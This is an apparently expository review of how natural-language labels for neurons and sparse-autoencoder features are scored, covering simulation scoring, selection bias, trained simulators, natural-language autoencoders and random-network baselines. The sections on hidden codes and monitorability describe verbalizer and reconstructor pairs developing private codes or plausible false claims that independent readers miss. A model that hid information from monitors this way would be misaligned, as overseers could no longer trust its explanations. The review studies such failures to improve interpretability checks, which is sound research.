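A feature may never activate on a new corpus, which leaves nothing to score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* studied a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. In 10 million tokens of one web corpus, 15% of the features were never active, compared with only 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A researcher who moves to another corpus and drops the inactive features is therefore scoring a different, less specialized set.

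To tell these causes apart, a researcher could have the explainer write one label from each of two corpora, then score both labels on several separate samples from each corpus.

- If a label's score varies as much between samples of one corpus as between the two corpora, the drop is probably noise.
- If the label from the new corpus does well on both, the original label was too narrow or named the wrong concept.
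- If each label does well only on its own corpus, the feature may have two meanings, or both labels may be special cases of something that neither names. "Years" from history books and "part numbers" from a catalogue would give this result for a feature that is active on four-digit numbers.

### Near misses

Even a large random sample may contain few near misses. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, which makes random inactive passages very diverse.

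*Hard negatives* are inactive passages that a researcher chooses because they resemble active ones. According to McCann, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma et al.) proposed counterexamples that match the activating text in meaning. For the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a useful counterexample would be a passage about a bus stop or a driver who stops at a light.

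These passages lower a score more when the test includes more of them. Suppose the "stop" feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and the simulator predicts activity on every "stop".

| Occurrences of "stop" on which the feature is inactive | Score for "the word stop" | Score for the correct label, applied perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The same label may score 0.30 on a test full of near misses and 0.70 on an easier one. A near-miss test is best for comparing rival labels on the same passages, because its absolute scores depend on how the researcher built it. A weak simulator could also fail to apply the correct label to such similar passages, which would make that label look worse than it is.

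Near misses show where the label predicts activity but the feature is inactive, so they can't reveal activations that the label omits. For the label about buffers, passages about buffers that don't activate the feature would test whether the label is too broad, but they wouldn't reveal that the feature also activates on Buffy.

### Passages that activate a similar feature

McCann instead asks whether a label distinguishes its feature from others in the same autoencoder, using labels that experts wrote for features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. McCann counts 722 features but only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features. The two sources should contribute 746 features after one duplicate is removed, and McCann doesn't explain the difference, so the percentages may be slightly off.

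Sharing a label isn't necessarily a mistake, since many of these features are in different layers, and features in two layers can respond to the same text. But some experts noted that individual "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, which suggests that the labels left out real differences. Humans wrote these labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but hasn't measured it.

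McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to test for this. For a feature $f$ with label $E$, it uses a set $D(f)$ of $k$ other features that are active on much the same text:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f,E)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in D(f)}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\big]$$

Here $t^+$ is a passage on which $f$ is active and the similar feature $g$ is not, and $t^-$ is a passage on which $g$ is active and $f$ is not. $J$ is the probability that a language model, given the label, assigns to the feature being active on the passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to $t^+$ than to $t^-$. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

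A label based on a mistaken expectation could score even lower. Suppose the autoencoder has one feature for four-digit numbers, labeled "years", and a second feature that is active on years. Passages that activate only the first might mention the size of an army, and passages that activate only the second might mention "AD 79". A model given the label "years" will choose the wrong passage every time, so the label scores 0 against the second feature.

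The method finds these passages from the subject model's own activations, so nobody has to guess what a near miss looks like. But it needs the autoencoder to have a similar feature. If there is no feature for calendar years, the test may never include "AD 79". The method also can't compare two features that are active on exactly the same passages, since no passage activates only one of them.

McCann gives a procedure for the score but doesn't run it, so there are no results showing whether it separates good labels from bad ones. McCann estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also suggests taking counterexamples from similar features, and cites earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels didn't distinguish between very similar features. Many current labels would probably do poorly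 on such a test.

### Choosing passages without relying on the same expectations

The easiest way to get near misses is to ask a language model to write some, but the model will rely on its own associations with the concept. Given the label about buffers, it might write about walls, cushions and emergency savings, but it is unlikely to write about a television character. Searching a corpus for passages with a similar meaning has the same weakness, because the program that measures similarity was also trained on human text.

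Model-written passages can still be useful. The researcher runs the subject model on them, so a disagreement between label and feature is real regardless of who wrote the passage. Finding no disagreement is less informative, because the model that wrote the passages may have missed the same cases as the explainer.

Other ways of choosing passages depend less on anyone's idea of the concept. Sampling from every level of the feature's activations turned up Buffy. Similar features can supply counterexamples. A program can also edit passages by rule, such as replacing each number with a random one of the same length, and record whether the feature stays active. However, the feature might stop activating only because the edited text is odd.

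A researcher can also run the subject model and a simulator that needs little compute over a large random sample, then read the passages on which they disagree most. This is a good way to find out what is wrong with a label, but not how often it is wrong, because the researcher picked those passages for their disagreement. To estimate an error rate, the researcher has to use the whole random sample, or a sample from each activation level weighted by how common that level is in ordinary text.

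## Labels selected or trained to score well

In the ordinary procedure, the simulator has no influence on the label it scores. This protection weakens once researchers use the score to choose labels. In *best-of-k selection*, the explainer writes k labels for a feature, the simulator scores them all, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Keeping the best of several labels

In a hypothetical example, one feature has four labels. A label's true quality here means the score it would get from a simulator that applied its words without mistakes. Simulators A and B both make mistakes, and their mistakes are unrelated.

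| Label | True quality | A's error | A's score | B's error | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | +0.06 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.40 | +0.02 | 0.42 | +0.01 | 0.41 |
| *Mean* | *0.50* | *0.00* | *0.50* | *0.00* | *0.50* |

A's errors average zero, so A is not biased towards these labels as a group. But a researcher who selects by A's scores will choose label 2, whose score of 0.65 is 0.15 too high, and discard the best label. A label selected for its high score is more likely than other labels to be one that the simulator overrates.

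When B rescores label 2, the score is 0.48, close to the label's true quality. This score is fair because B's errors played no part in the choice. If B's scores had been used to choose the label, label 1 would have won with 0.66, and B's score would have been the inflated one.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the winner's score is too high on average by

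$$m_k\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. Putting $\sigma_q^2$ on top instead gives the winner's real advantage over an average label. With $\sigma_q = 0.10$ and $\sigma_e = 0.05$:

| Labels per feature | $m_k$ | Real improvement | Inflation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
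| 25 | 1.97 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Selection is worthwhile here because four fifths of the gain is real, but that share would fall to one fifth if the two standard deviations were swapped. Selection therefore does the most harm when the candidates are about equally good and the simulator is unreliable.

If B's errors are as large as A's and have a correlation of $\rho$ with them, B inflates the winner's score by $\rho$ times as much as A does. At a correlation of 0.5, rescoring with B removes half of the inflation, and at 1 it removes none. For example, if A and B both apply the correct label "four-digit numbers" poorly, B will give "years" the higher score, just as A did.

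### Transluce's trained simulator

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research group Transluce used best-of-k selection to label all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. Their explainer, GPT-4o-mini, wrote many labels for each neuron. To make the labels more varied, they changed the number of example passages (from 10 to 20) and the worked example in the prompt. They scored each label on the 20 passages from a separate validation set that most strongly activated the neuron, plus five random passages.

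Candidate labels for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, a label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Differences that large are unlikely to be mostly simulator error.

Prompting a large simulator was too slow for this many labels, so the team trained a small one. They did it in several steps:

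1. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict neurons' real activations, given a passage and a randomly chosen label.
2. They used this first simulator to pick the best labels for another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on those labels.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the one that scored highest for each, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write labels like the winners.
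4. For the published database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 labels per neuron and the simulator picked one.

How a simulator scores labels affects the second simulator's training, the explainer's training and the final choice of label. If the first simulator misinterpreted a phrase in a way that raised scores, each later step could make that phrase more common.

The simulator also began as a copy of the subject model, so training on real activations might teach it to use its own versions of the neurons it predicts. That would raise its accuracy without making the labels better.

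Scores rose with the number of candidate labels, quickly at first and then more slowly. The original explainer would have needed about 150 labels to match the fine-tuned explainer's best of 50. In most layers, the most common scores were around 0.5 or higher, whereas in the study by Bills and colleagues they were mostly near 0. This difference can't be attributed to selection alone, because the two studies also used different subject models, passages and simulators.

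### How Transluce checked the scores

The first check tested whether labels had been selected because the validation passages happened to suit them. On 100 neurons, the selected labels scored only 0.04 lower on a held-out test set than on the validation passages. This is good evidence that luck with the passages was a small problem. It doesn't rule out misreadings, since the same simulator scored both sets and would have misread a label the same way each time.

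Choi and colleagues recognized that their simulator might favour automated labels because it was trained on them. As a second check, they compared automated and human labels for 100 neurons using both that simulator and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that they prompted without fine-tuning.

| Labels | Fine-tuned simulator | Prompted Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, best of 25 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human | 0.55 | 0.34 |

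The automated labels' lead over the human labels shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores fell, and the lead stayed about the same relative to them (11% and 12%). The human labels lost nearly as much as the automated ones. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the prompted simulator being worse at the task, not from the loss of an advantage that only the automated labels had.

The human labels are a poor neutral standard, however. The annotator, one of the authors, could see the fine-tuned simulator's score and revise a label to raise it, and tried about three labels per neuron. Both sets of labels were therefore selected using the same simulator. The second simulator was also a Llama model, so it may misinterpret some labels in the same way as the first.

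Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could teach a simulator to link labels to activations in ways that people can't interpret, which could raise the scores of less readable labels. They suggest training the simulator on the activations that a person would predict from each label. That would discourage such uninterpretable links, but not shared expectations such as "years".

### Revising a label until its score rises

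In best-of-k selection, the explainer writes its candidate labels without access to their scores. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses scores to guide new labels. It first divides a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings. For each meaning, a language model is given the earlier labels with their scores and writes a new label intended to score higher.

The full system had a higher average score than a version without the revisions in all 12 layers tested, four in each of three open models. The gains were about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Qwen3-4B, for example, revision raised the average score from 0.489 to 0.589. Most of the improvement came within five rounds.

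Some of that gain is probably real, since a vague first draft leaves plenty to fix. But revision can exploit a simulator's mistakes more efficiently than selection can. If the word "bridges" raises the score of a label for conjunctions, the writer can keep the word and build on it without identifying why it works. With independent drafts, each draft would have to include the word by chance.

Feedback also means that the scoring passages are no longer fully held out. Liu and colleagues describe the score as measuring predictions on held-out passages, which are new to the writer when it produces the first draft. Once scores on those passages guide the revisions, the writer gains information about them. A fair estimate of the gain would compare the first and last versions of each label on fresh passages, with a simulator that had no part in the revisions.

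### When writer and reader train together

Natural-language autoencoders take this much further, because the verbalizer that writes the text and the reconstructor that reads it adapt to each other. Their texts describe whole activations, not single features, so results about these systems apply to feature labels only by analogy.

In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the activation $h$, a long list of numbers, goes into the verbalizer's prompt in the place of a word. For the open models, the verbalizer then writes a group of different texts about it. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model cut off at the layer that $h$ came from. It turns each text $z$ into a list of numbers $\hat{h}(z)$, and the text earns the reward

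$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

which is highest when the two lists match. One update makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts like those that earned the most in their group. Another trains the reconstructor to get closer to $h$ from the same texts.

The first update resembles best-of-k selection, and the second resembles fine-tuning a simulator on an explainer's labels. Transluce took each kind of step only a few times. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained their standard version for 500 rounds.

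The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

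### Codes in the phrasing and codes in the claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their finished systems by changing the texts without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French all did little damage to the reconstruction, and the damage didn't grow during training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* ran a similar test on a publicly released system. It measured how far rewriting a text moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance to the reconstruction from a text about a different activation. The median paraphrase moved it by only 2.1%. Shuffling the words moved it by about 15%, so the pair may rely on word order a little. The paraphraser and the verbalizer both came from Qwen2.5-7B, so a convention they both inherited from it could have survived the rewriting.

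These results seem to conflict with Dingeto's finding of private codes in toy systems. When Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor, overall reconstruction quality fell by 0.17 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The two kinds of test can give different results because they detect different codes. Suppose a verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the object in a story is a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to read "mirror" as "lamp". A paraphrase might change "mirror" to "looking glass", and a translation into French would use the French word for mirror. A reconstructor with a good grasp of synonyms could still recover the lamp, so neither the paraphrase nor the translation would expose the code. An independent reconstructor would take "mirror" to mean a mirror, and the reconstruction would get worse.

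Dingeto's codes seem to be of this kind. Another independent reconstructor was trained on templates that shared only the slot words, with different sentence frames and a different slot order, and its results differed by no more than about 0.05. The paraphrase tests on the larger systems are therefore good evidence against codes in the phrasing, but weaker evidence against codes made of false claims.

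### False claims that still identify the activation

A text can also be false without using a code. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used the reconstructor to match each of the verbalizer's texts about 40 conversations to its activation. The matches were correct 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When another model had falsified one claim in each text, they were still correct 94.9% of the time.

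In one conversation, the verbalizer's text contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The altered version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original reconstruction was at an angle of about 22 degrees to the true activation, and changes like this hardly affected it.

| Change to the text | Average increase in the angle |
|---|---|
| One claim falsified, nearly the same words | 0.06° |
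| Every claim kept, lightly reworded | 1.78° |
| Text about a different conversation | 23.86° |

Rewording a text without changing its claims did about thirty times as much damage as falsifying a claim. The study covers one released system and treats the verbalizer's original text as true, which it may not be. It also tests only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the subject model is planning or computing.

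Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, and that the text can still be wrong about what the activation does. They see a similar weakness in feature labels that name something merely correlated with the feature, although simulation scoring at least checks such labels token by token.

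False claims may even help the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones did the most damage on average, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. This is probably because a plausible false detail still indicates the right topic.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found signs that training encourages such details. They trained autoencoders for three open models and had a language model check each claim in the autoencoders' texts against the source text. As reconstruction improved, the texts better distinguished cases as similar as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose, to between 78% and 84%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues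 had found a substantial but roughly constant rate in their own systems, so the rise may depend on the model or on how the judge counts claims.

In one example, the verbalizer's text gives the surname of a singer named Grizzell variously as Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. Two of these false names look a lot like the true one, and a reconstructor could plausibly recover some information from the resemblance.

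### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. When several activations fit a text, the reconstructor's best single guess depends only on their average. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error it can achieve is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit text $z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error is 2 with or without the text, so a true and useful statement earns nothing.

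Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the text "east or west" is enough to identify east, so it earns a reward. In the three models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in useful information, slowed the growth of unsupported claims and produced fewer writing faults than the standard method. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, not on whether the text is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour unsupported wording.

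For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge the claims it could check, rewarding true ones and penalizing false ones. Those claims became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are seldom false. Rewarding a feature label only for being true might well make it vaguer too, such as "food" instead of "names of cheeses".

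They also found that more training on the reconstruction reward isn't always better. Two of their tests measured whether the texts reveal the period of a book excerpt and a plausible method behind a mathematical answer. Performance on both tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that affect the reconstruction. One version selected the texts that scored best on the new reward, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, but an independent check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

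### What an independent reader can detect

An independent reader can reveal a code whose meaning comes from training or selection that involved the first reader. The new reader must not have learned from the writer's output, or it may have learned the code too. It must also be competent, which a researcher can check by testing whether true claims still help it. Dingeto's independent reconstructor met both conditions.

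Plausible falsehoods are different, because the new reader can use them too. Lek and colleagues studied four publicly released autoencoders and found that more than three quarters of the claims in their texts were unsupported or contradicted by the source. Yet a separate language model, given only the text, picked the source's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. The true claims must account for some of that success, but the false ones clearly didn't prevent it.

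Selecting for a high score can make falsehoods harder to catch. Dingeto replaced a true word in a text with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction, which is a form of best-of-k selection. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a false word normally incurs. A second reader with similar associations would probably miss many of the same falsehoods.

Simple classifiers that read the activation itself did better, because the altered text couldn't influence them. They separated true words from false ones with 0.95 accuracy (chance is 0.5), but only after Dingeto had further trained the subject model to keep the relevant words easy to read from its activations. Without that training, their accuracy was 0.51.

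A researcher can check a feature label without retraining the subject model, because the feature's true activations are available for any text. But a second simulator, like a set of held-out passages, provides an independent check only until someone uses it to choose between labels. If a researcher selects the labels that the first simulator scores highest and then discards those that the second scores badly, neither simulator's score is an independent check on the remaining labels.

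## Whether a high score shows what the feature computes

If a simulator applied every label without mistakes or bias, and the test passages themselves gave no clues about when the feature is active, a high score would be good evidence that the label predicts when the feature is active. It would not show why the feature is active or how it affects the subject model's output.

Suppose a researcher tests a feature on a collection of letters. In every letter, the feature is active on the recipient's name, such as "Maria" in "Dear Maria". Its label is "the recipient's name".

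| Claim | In the example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The feature is active on recipients' names | Simulation scoring |
| Condition | It is active because the word is a name, not because it follows "Dear" | Change the text to "Dear table" and run the network again |
| Effect | It makes a comma more likely as the next token | Change the feature's activation and measure the output |

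The labels "the recipient's name" and "the word after 'Dear'" would both score 1 on these letters, because they lead to the same predictions. Neither label mentions the comma. A label that predicted perfectly on every possible text would also have the condition right, or very nearly. But real tests use text that people have written, which rarely includes cases that could distinguish these labels, such as a letter addressed to a table.

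### OpenAI's most confident labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested both whether labels predict neurons' activations and whether they describe the neurons' causal effects. It sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

To test the predictions, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then recorded whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its label (precision), and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the label (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, while labels assigned to random neurons scored 0.

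One neuron had the label "years, specifically four-digit years". It was active on "1959" in a sentence about Cuba but inactive on "2003", and it was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

Among these 300 labels, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, which makes this less surprising. The F1 test was also stricter in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero, while simulation scoring uses a correlation that depends mostly on strong activations. A label can therefore describe a neuron's strongest activations well and still have low recall.

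To test a neuron's effect on the model's output, the researchers swapped its activations between two prompts. Suppose a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is". Giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming capital cities.

The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so they swapped groups of neurons from the same layer. Groups chosen for their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as random groups did, though groups chosen for labels about numbers did somewhat better. Groups chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

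These results are a reason for caution when using labels to choose which neurons to edit in a model. They are less a criticism of simulation scoring itself, since OpenAI had said that its labels describe only what activates a neuron. They also concern individual neurons in an old model, with labels written in 2023. Later work has mostly tested sparse autoencoder features and has found other reasons to doubt what a high score shows.

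### Features from random networks

If a high score showed that a label describes something the network had learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

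| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones; a variant keeps the trained token embeddings |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Control | The weights are trained, but each token's input is fresh random noise every time it occurs |

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. In every version except the control, a token has the same embedding each time it appears.

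Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and judged the labels, for 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

Heap and colleagues didn't run simulation scoring, but the result probably applies to it too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes fuzzing as the score closest to simulation, because simulating a sparse feature mostly means identifying the tokens on which it is active.

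Another measurement did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$, counted over the examples the explainer received. With a base-2 logarithm, the entropy $H$ is 0 for a feature active only on the word "papers" and 3 for a feature equally active on eight different words.

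Features from random networks tended to have low entropy in every layer. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, and some features had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. These features respond to many different words that have something in common. The random networks lacked such features, but the average score did not show this difference.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained subject model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is on a token, and its decoder uses a stored direction for each feature to rebuild the subject model's activations.

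For each version, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features of Gemma 2 2B, then used each label to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Version of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | Average accuracy 0.90 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting values | Average accuracy 0.88 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | About 30% of features above 0.7 |

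The result of 0.88 is easy to misread because a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder in that version was free to learn. The restriction on the decoder was also fairly loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. After a turn that large, the direction has a component of 0.6 at right angles to where it started, and training can point this component wherever it is useful. The version with a random encoder is a better test of whether random activation patterns get good labels, and most of its features did not get them.

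Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the features could be used to edit facts. Given "Paris is in France", they copied selected feature values from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The SAE with the restricted decoder scored 0.73, the fully trained one 0.72 and the one with a random encoder 0.64. This test doesn't use labels, so a bias in reading labels can't explain the similar scores.

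In one experiment, four kinds of SAE were trained on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Even a perfectly accurate label can therefore describe an SAE feature that isn't one of the units the data were made from.

### Two readings of the random baselines

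A good score seems to require a consistent relation between the text and the activations. The control used the same kind of text and the same judge, but its features scored near chance. The scores on random networks therefore can't come only from the explainer and judge favoring patterns that are familiar from text, whatever the network does.

A feature in a random network can still track a particular word. If "papers" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it will leave a recognizable trace in later layers even when every weight is random, and an SAE can detect that trace. The label "the word 'papers'" would then be true and deserve its high score. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may be faithfully describing a very simple computation.

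The labels they published support a mixture of the two explanations. Here are three features from random networks, with the passages that activated them most:

| Active on | What the passages were about | Label, in short |
|---|---|---|
| "papers" | Abrasive papers, written work, vehicle documents | The word "papers", in contexts about written documents |
| "trainers" | Tennis coaches, training equipment, shoes | People who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
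| "Stark" | Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | People or bodies with authority over something |

In each case the explainer added a meaning that a network with random weights could hardly have represented. Some of these meanings would still help a judge. For example, a judge given the label "people who train others" will accept passages about tennis trainers and might reject passages where "trainers" means shoes. Heap and colleagues don't list scores for these individual features, so it isn't clear how well these labels scored.

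Neither study proves that a shared prior raised the scores. Each study used one model to both write and judge the labels, and neither tried a different judge. We would also expect trained and random networks to have similar average scores if nearly all the labels were true.

Random networks could still be useful for testing shared priors, because the correct label for many of their features is just a token. A researcher could compare the labels "written documents" and "the word 'papers'" on passages where "papers" means sandpaper and on passages that discuss documents without using the word. If "written documents" scored well on ordinary text but badly on these passages, its high score would have come from the word's usual meaning, even though the feature responds to the token.

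The baselines show that a label can be true and score well even though the feature contributes to nothing the network has learned. The random networks are very bad at predicting the next token, whether or not they have a feature for "papers".

### Putting simulated activations back into the network

In its ablation check, OpenAI put simulated activations into the network for one neuron at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this for an entire component of one layer.

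They first trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that imitates one block of the network using sparse features. Theirs replaced a block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M and had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama then predicted each feature's activation from its label and the text, using the same expected value as in simulation scoring. Finally, they put these predictions into the network and measured how well the network predicted the next token.

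| Version of the layer | Performance equivalent to training Pythia on |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% of the data |
| Transcoder with its real activations | About 25% |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated | About 10–15% |

Setting the transcoder's output to zero did about as much damage as simulating it. Predicting that every feature was inactive, without using the labels, would therefore have worked nearly as well. When Paulo and Belrose simulated only some of the features, the result was slightly better than setting those features to zero if they chose the ones with the best detection scores, and worse if they chose at random.

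Llama predicted high activations far too often, so Paulo and Belrose got these results only after rescaling its predictions for each feature to match how often that feature actually takes each value. Without this step, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. Simulation scores can fail to reflect much of this overprediction, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

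The main reason for the failure is that small error rates add up over thousands of features. In a similar experiment on Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI used an SAE with 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active on a given token. Using the labels, the simulator correctly identified about 90% of inactive features as inactive. The number of errors this implies is easy to work out:

| Inactive features identified correctly | Features wrongly predicted active |
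|---|---|
| 90% | About 13,000 |
| 99% | About 1,300 |
| 99.9% | About 130 |
| 99.99% | About 13 |

Even if each label were right on 99.9% of tokens, the false activations would outnumber the real ones. Such a label could still have an excellent simulation score, since the score covers one feature at a time and only a few passages.

The simulator also found only 42% of the active features when the labels came from examples at all activation levels, and 34% when they came from the strongest examples. Among active features, the correlation between predicted and true strength was only 0.16 to 0.21. This correlation isn't comparable with an ordinary simulation score, much of which comes from telling active tokens from inactive ones.

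The labels themselves probably lack detail. A weak simulator could be part of the cause, but replacing the small Llama with the 70-billion-parameter version raised the share of active features the simulator found only from 42% to 44%. Paulo and Belrose also concluded that the labels for their transcoder lacked detail, and suggested showing the explainer pairs of very similar features so that it has to describe what distinguishes them.

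Replacement tests measure a simulator's errors by how much they damage the network's output, and no reader's expectations can influence that damage. But they still test only how well the simulator predicts activity. If a simulator predicted activity on every recipient's name in ordinary letters, the network would work as well as before the replacement, even though the feature responds to "Dear".

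### What a feature does to the output

Standard labels can't be expected to describe a feature's effects on the model's output, because the explainer receives only text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the explainer evidence about those effects. One of their features is active mainly in text about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. The two observations together, but neither alone, suggest a feature for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war".

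They used two ways of finding out what a feature promotes. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each possible next token:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step before it makes a prediction. The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The other method strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 random pieces of text and records which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, GPT-4o-mini turned the list of tokens into a label.

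Gur-Arieh and colleagues then gave every label two tests.

- **Input:** Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation.
- **Output:** The subject model wrote text with the feature strengthened, and again with each of two random features strengthened. The label passed if GPT-4o-mini could pick out the right set of texts, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

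Labels based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and labels based on output did better on the output test. The gaps varied, with the largest at 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

The study also included Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. These labels did best on the input test, but the output-based labels beat them on the output test. Selecting labels by simulation score evidently makes them better descriptions of what activates a neuron without making them good descriptions of the neuron's effect.

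But both tests are lenient. The label "years" would pass the input test for a feature that activates on four-digit numbers, because sentences about years would activate it more than neutral sentences would. The output test compares a feature with two random ones, so a label that gives only the general theme is usually enough to pass, much as "years" easily passes the shuffled-label control. GPT-4o-mini also both wrote the labels and judged the outputs, so it may have interpreted the labels the same way in both roles.

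Scores of the second kind are a form of *intervention scoring*. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe this as changing the model along a feature's direction and measuring how well a label predicts the result. They give *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues as examples.

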